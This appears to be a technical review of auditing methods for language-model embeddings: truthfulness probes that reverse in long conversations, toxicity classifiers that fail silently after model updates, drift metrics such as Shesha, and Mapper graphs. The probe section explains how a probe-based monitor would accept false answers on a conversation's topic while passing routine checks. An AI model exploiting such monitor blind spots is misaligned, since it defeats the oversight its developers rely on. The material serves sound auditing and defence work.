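Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. This margin measures how well the probe separates the two answers, whereas the margin used so far was between class scores. A question adds 5 to the total if the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −3, and it adds −3 if the scores are −1 and 2.

The total can stay positive even when some questions reverse. Suppose each of ten questions adds 5 at first, and four of them later fall to −3. The total drops from 50 to 18, which is still positive, but the probe now ranks the wrong answer above the right one on four questions. The auditor should therefore also report the share of questions that reverse.

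In the first experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the margin became negative. A similar direction for ethical answers also reversed. The probe may have been tracking the answer the model was expected to give all along, rather than factuality. The researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data, which forced the probe to find a direction that worked with and without the instruction.

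They then replayed two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. In the first conversation, for example, the probe came to score the claim that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than its denial.

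Talking to Gemma directly about consciousness had a similar effect to replaying conversations from elsewhere. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting its representations to a role suggested by the conversation. If so, the direction reflects what the current speaker would call true, and its reversal doesn't show that the model's own beliefs have changed.

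The general questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the probe worked best on them, and they included the target conversations when comparing layers. The reversal doesn't depend on this choice, because it appeared throughout the later layers, starting about a third of the way through the model.

Behavioural tests would already have revealed a problem, because the model's answers changed in these conversations. The embeddings also show that a monitor built on a probe would have accepted false answers about the conversation's topic if it accepted any answer on the "factual" side. Regular checks with general questions would not have exposed this fault, because the probe still worked on them. Auditors should therefore validate probes on long conversations, using questions about the conversation's topic. They should check steering in the same way, because moving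 activations along one direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

### Safety classifiers on frozen embeddings

Developers also train small classifiers on a language model's embeddings to detect toxic or dangerous text. If they update the language model but not the classifier, the classifier's weights may no longer suit the new embeddings.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this risk with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They extracted last-token embeddings from two Qwen models, scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on 7,000 of the comments. This classifier's AUROC on unaltered test embeddings was between 0.85 and 0.90. They then perturbed the test embeddings by increasing amounts, scaled them back to length 1 and applied the same classifier.

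Perturbations below 0.01 reduced the AUROC by less than 5%, but those above 0.02 lowered it to about 0.50, which is chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. Confidence stayed high because a large random change often moves a score far onto the wrong side of the boundary.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the perturbation as a turn of about one degree, but in their main version it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself.

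A second version adds one fixed vector to all the embeddings, and here 0.02 does correspond to about one degree. This shifts every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, and scaling the embeddings back to length 1 changes that only slightly. The AUROC should therefore hardly change, just as model B's stayed at 1 after the new scanner shifted every input. But Sahoo and colleagues report that even with this version, the AUROC fell close to chance at the largest sizes tested. Their published formulas don't explain this, so somebody should rerun the public code before relying on the result.

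Their explanation for the effect of random noise is also incomplete. They estimate that the squared signal is 2.8 times the noise variance at a perturbation of 0.02. At that ratio, normally distributed noise would change the sign of a typical score only about 5% of the time, which is far from chance. Standardisation may be the missing cause, because the classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the training comments. Noise of 0.02 could therefore swamp any coordinate that normally varies by much less.

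Random noise is also a poor substitute for a model update because it is drawn separately for each comment. An update changes the network once, so the embeddings of similar comments will probably move in similar ways. This shared movement may preserve information that independent noise would destroy. The old classifier could fail in either case, but after a shared movement, a new threshold or readout might restore performance, as it did for the speech detector SSL-AASIST.

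Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations may not resemble real updates and that they don't know how large real drift is, but they argue that the experiment probably understates the danger. An auditor could test this by embedding the same labelled comments with two successive releases of a model, applying the old classifier to both sets, and then trying a new threshold and a new readout.

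The researchers recommend retraining the classifier after every update, a precaution that takes little effort whatever the size of the risk. They also argue that nobody can reliably detect such failures without labelled data, but comparing the classifier's predictions on the same texts before and after an update would provide a strong warning without labels or embedding analysis. If an update reduced a balanced classifier to chance, about half of those predictions would change.

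The study also reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate. The silhouette score was 0.245 for the base model and 0.198 for the instruction-tuned one. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned model had 4 billion, so the difference could come from size.

### Geometric stability as a measure of drift

CKA is a common way to measure how much an update has rearranged a model's embeddings. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes an alternative called Shesha, which measures how consistently an embedding's coordinates arrange the inputs:

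1. Split the coordinates at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

A value near 1 means that both halves rank the pairs from closest to furthest in almost the same order. Across 2,463 combinations of encoder and transformation, this stability had a correlation of −0.01 with CKA, and Raju concludes that the two measure different properties. However, the correlation was 0.90 for random projections and −0.47 for embeddings reduced with PCA, so a different mix of transformations would have given a different overall correlation. For unmodified encoders, it was 0.31 to 0.34.

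*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) uses a different calculation to compare model versions. It defines drift as one minus the rank correlation between the pairwise distances in the old version and those in the new one. This calculation involves no splitting into halves, so it compares two models rather than measuring the internal consistency of one.

Raju compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using four types of prompt with 50 examples each. Average drift was 25.1% by this measure and 12.9% by CKA, which Raju presents as nearly twice the sensitivity. But the two measures have different scales, so a higher percentage doesn't by itself show greater sensitivity. A better measure of drift would predict failures more accurately or raise fewer false alarms, which other tests in the paper address.

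| Test | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with loss of accuracy, 26 sentence-embedding models | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| Correlation with loss of accuracy, 15 language models | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| AUROC for detecting drift after small changes to the weights | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| False alarms when accuracy fell by less than 1% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 44% |

Shesha clearly raised fewer false alarms than Procrustes distance, but almost the same number as CKA. The claim that it gives earlier warning comes from a test in which Raju gradually added noise and raised an alarm when a measure reached 5%. Shesha reached this threshold first in 19 of 26 models and tied with CKA in the other seven. On average, it reached the threshold at a noise level of 0.123, compared with 0.136 for CKA. A lower threshold for CKA might remove this lead, though it might also cause more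 false alarms.

The strength of the noise alone could explain much of the correlation between drift and accuracy, as with the corrupted images that Sabour and colleagues tested. In the sentence-embedding test, accuracy came from a cross-validated logistic regression, apparently trained on the noisy embeddings at each noise level. It therefore measured whether the embeddings still contained the information needed for classification, not whether a classifier trained before the noise was added would still work.

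Like CKA, Shesha's drift measure can miss an update that breaks a frozen safety classifier, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine distance the same. The more plausible of Raju's explanations for Shesha's advantage over CKA is that CKA mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance. Raju also cites CKA's insensitivity to rotation, but that can't explain the results for instruction tuning, because the drift formula used there ignores rotation too.

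A label-based version of Shesha predicted how easily embeddings could be steered, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. An older measure of class separation, the Fisher discriminant, did almost as well, at 0.89 to 0.95. The experiments steered embeddings by moving them along a probe's weights and recorded how much the probe's own accuracy fell, so they don't show whether Shesha predicts changes in the text a model writes.

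### Explaining clusters with Mapper graphs

When an auditor has no contrast set and wants to explore what a model's embeddings represent, a Mapper graph can summarise thousands of word embeddings as a network of clusters. The auditor first chooses a function that gives each embedding one number, such as its length. Suppose the lengths run from 10 to 20. The auditor divides this range into overlapping intervals, such as 10 to 13 and 12 to 15, and clusters the embeddings in each interval separately. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if they share an embedding. An embedding of length 12.5 falls into both intervals, so it can link a cluster in one to a cluster in the other.

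*Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues) gives an example in which a Mapper graph is easier to interpret than a projection. In a middle layer of BERT, PCA mixed "my", "your" and "our" in one region and "her", "his" and "their" in another, while UMAP split the six words into five mostly separate clusters. The Mapper graph showed one connected group that branched into separate nodes for the words.

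The graph doesn't explain what the words in a node have in common, so the tool asks a language model to describe them and then tests the description:

1. For each sentence in the node, the language model changes one other word and keeps the word under study. By default, it writes five variants.
2. The tool computes the new embedding of the word under study. It keeps a variant only if this embedding is closer, on average, to the node's members than they are to each other.
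3. The language model describes the remaining variants without seeing the first description.
4. The tool computes the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two descriptions, which gives a consistency score.

Yan and colleagues applied the tool to a version of BERT trained to classify the meanings of prepositions. At the first layer, nodes mixed uses of "since" that refer to time with uses that give a reason. At layer 6, the two meanings lay along one connected path, and at layer 12 they formed separate groups. The description of the path at layer 6 had a consistency score of 0.8.

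Yan and colleagues stress that a stable description can still be wrong. A vague description can score highly because it fits almost any text. One of the six experts who tried the tool called its descriptions "mostly accurate but a bit generic", and another wanted a reference point for a good score. The similarity between descriptions of unrelated nodes would provide one. If that similarity is typically 0.7, a score of 0.8 is weak evidence.

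The second step also discards useful evidence. Suppose a node is described as "uses of 'since' that refer to time". If changing a word makes "since" give a reason instead, and its embedding moves out of the node, that variant supports the description better than any that stays inside, but the tool drops it. An auditor should keep both kinds of variant and test whether the description predicts which ones leave the node. As with slice discovery, testing the description on new sentences is better than generating another description of the old ones.

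The tool can also build a perturbation trajectory by turning one sentence into another through small edits. In one example, the meaning of "about" changed over 13 intermediate sentences from an approximate amount ("about 20 minutes") to a topic and then to the cause of a feeling. The word's embedding passed through the three corresponding groups in the graph. The experiments used encoder models, and Yan and colleagues leave decoder-only models to future work. In those models, editing words after "about" would not change its embedding, so the auditor would have to edit the words before it or follow a later token.
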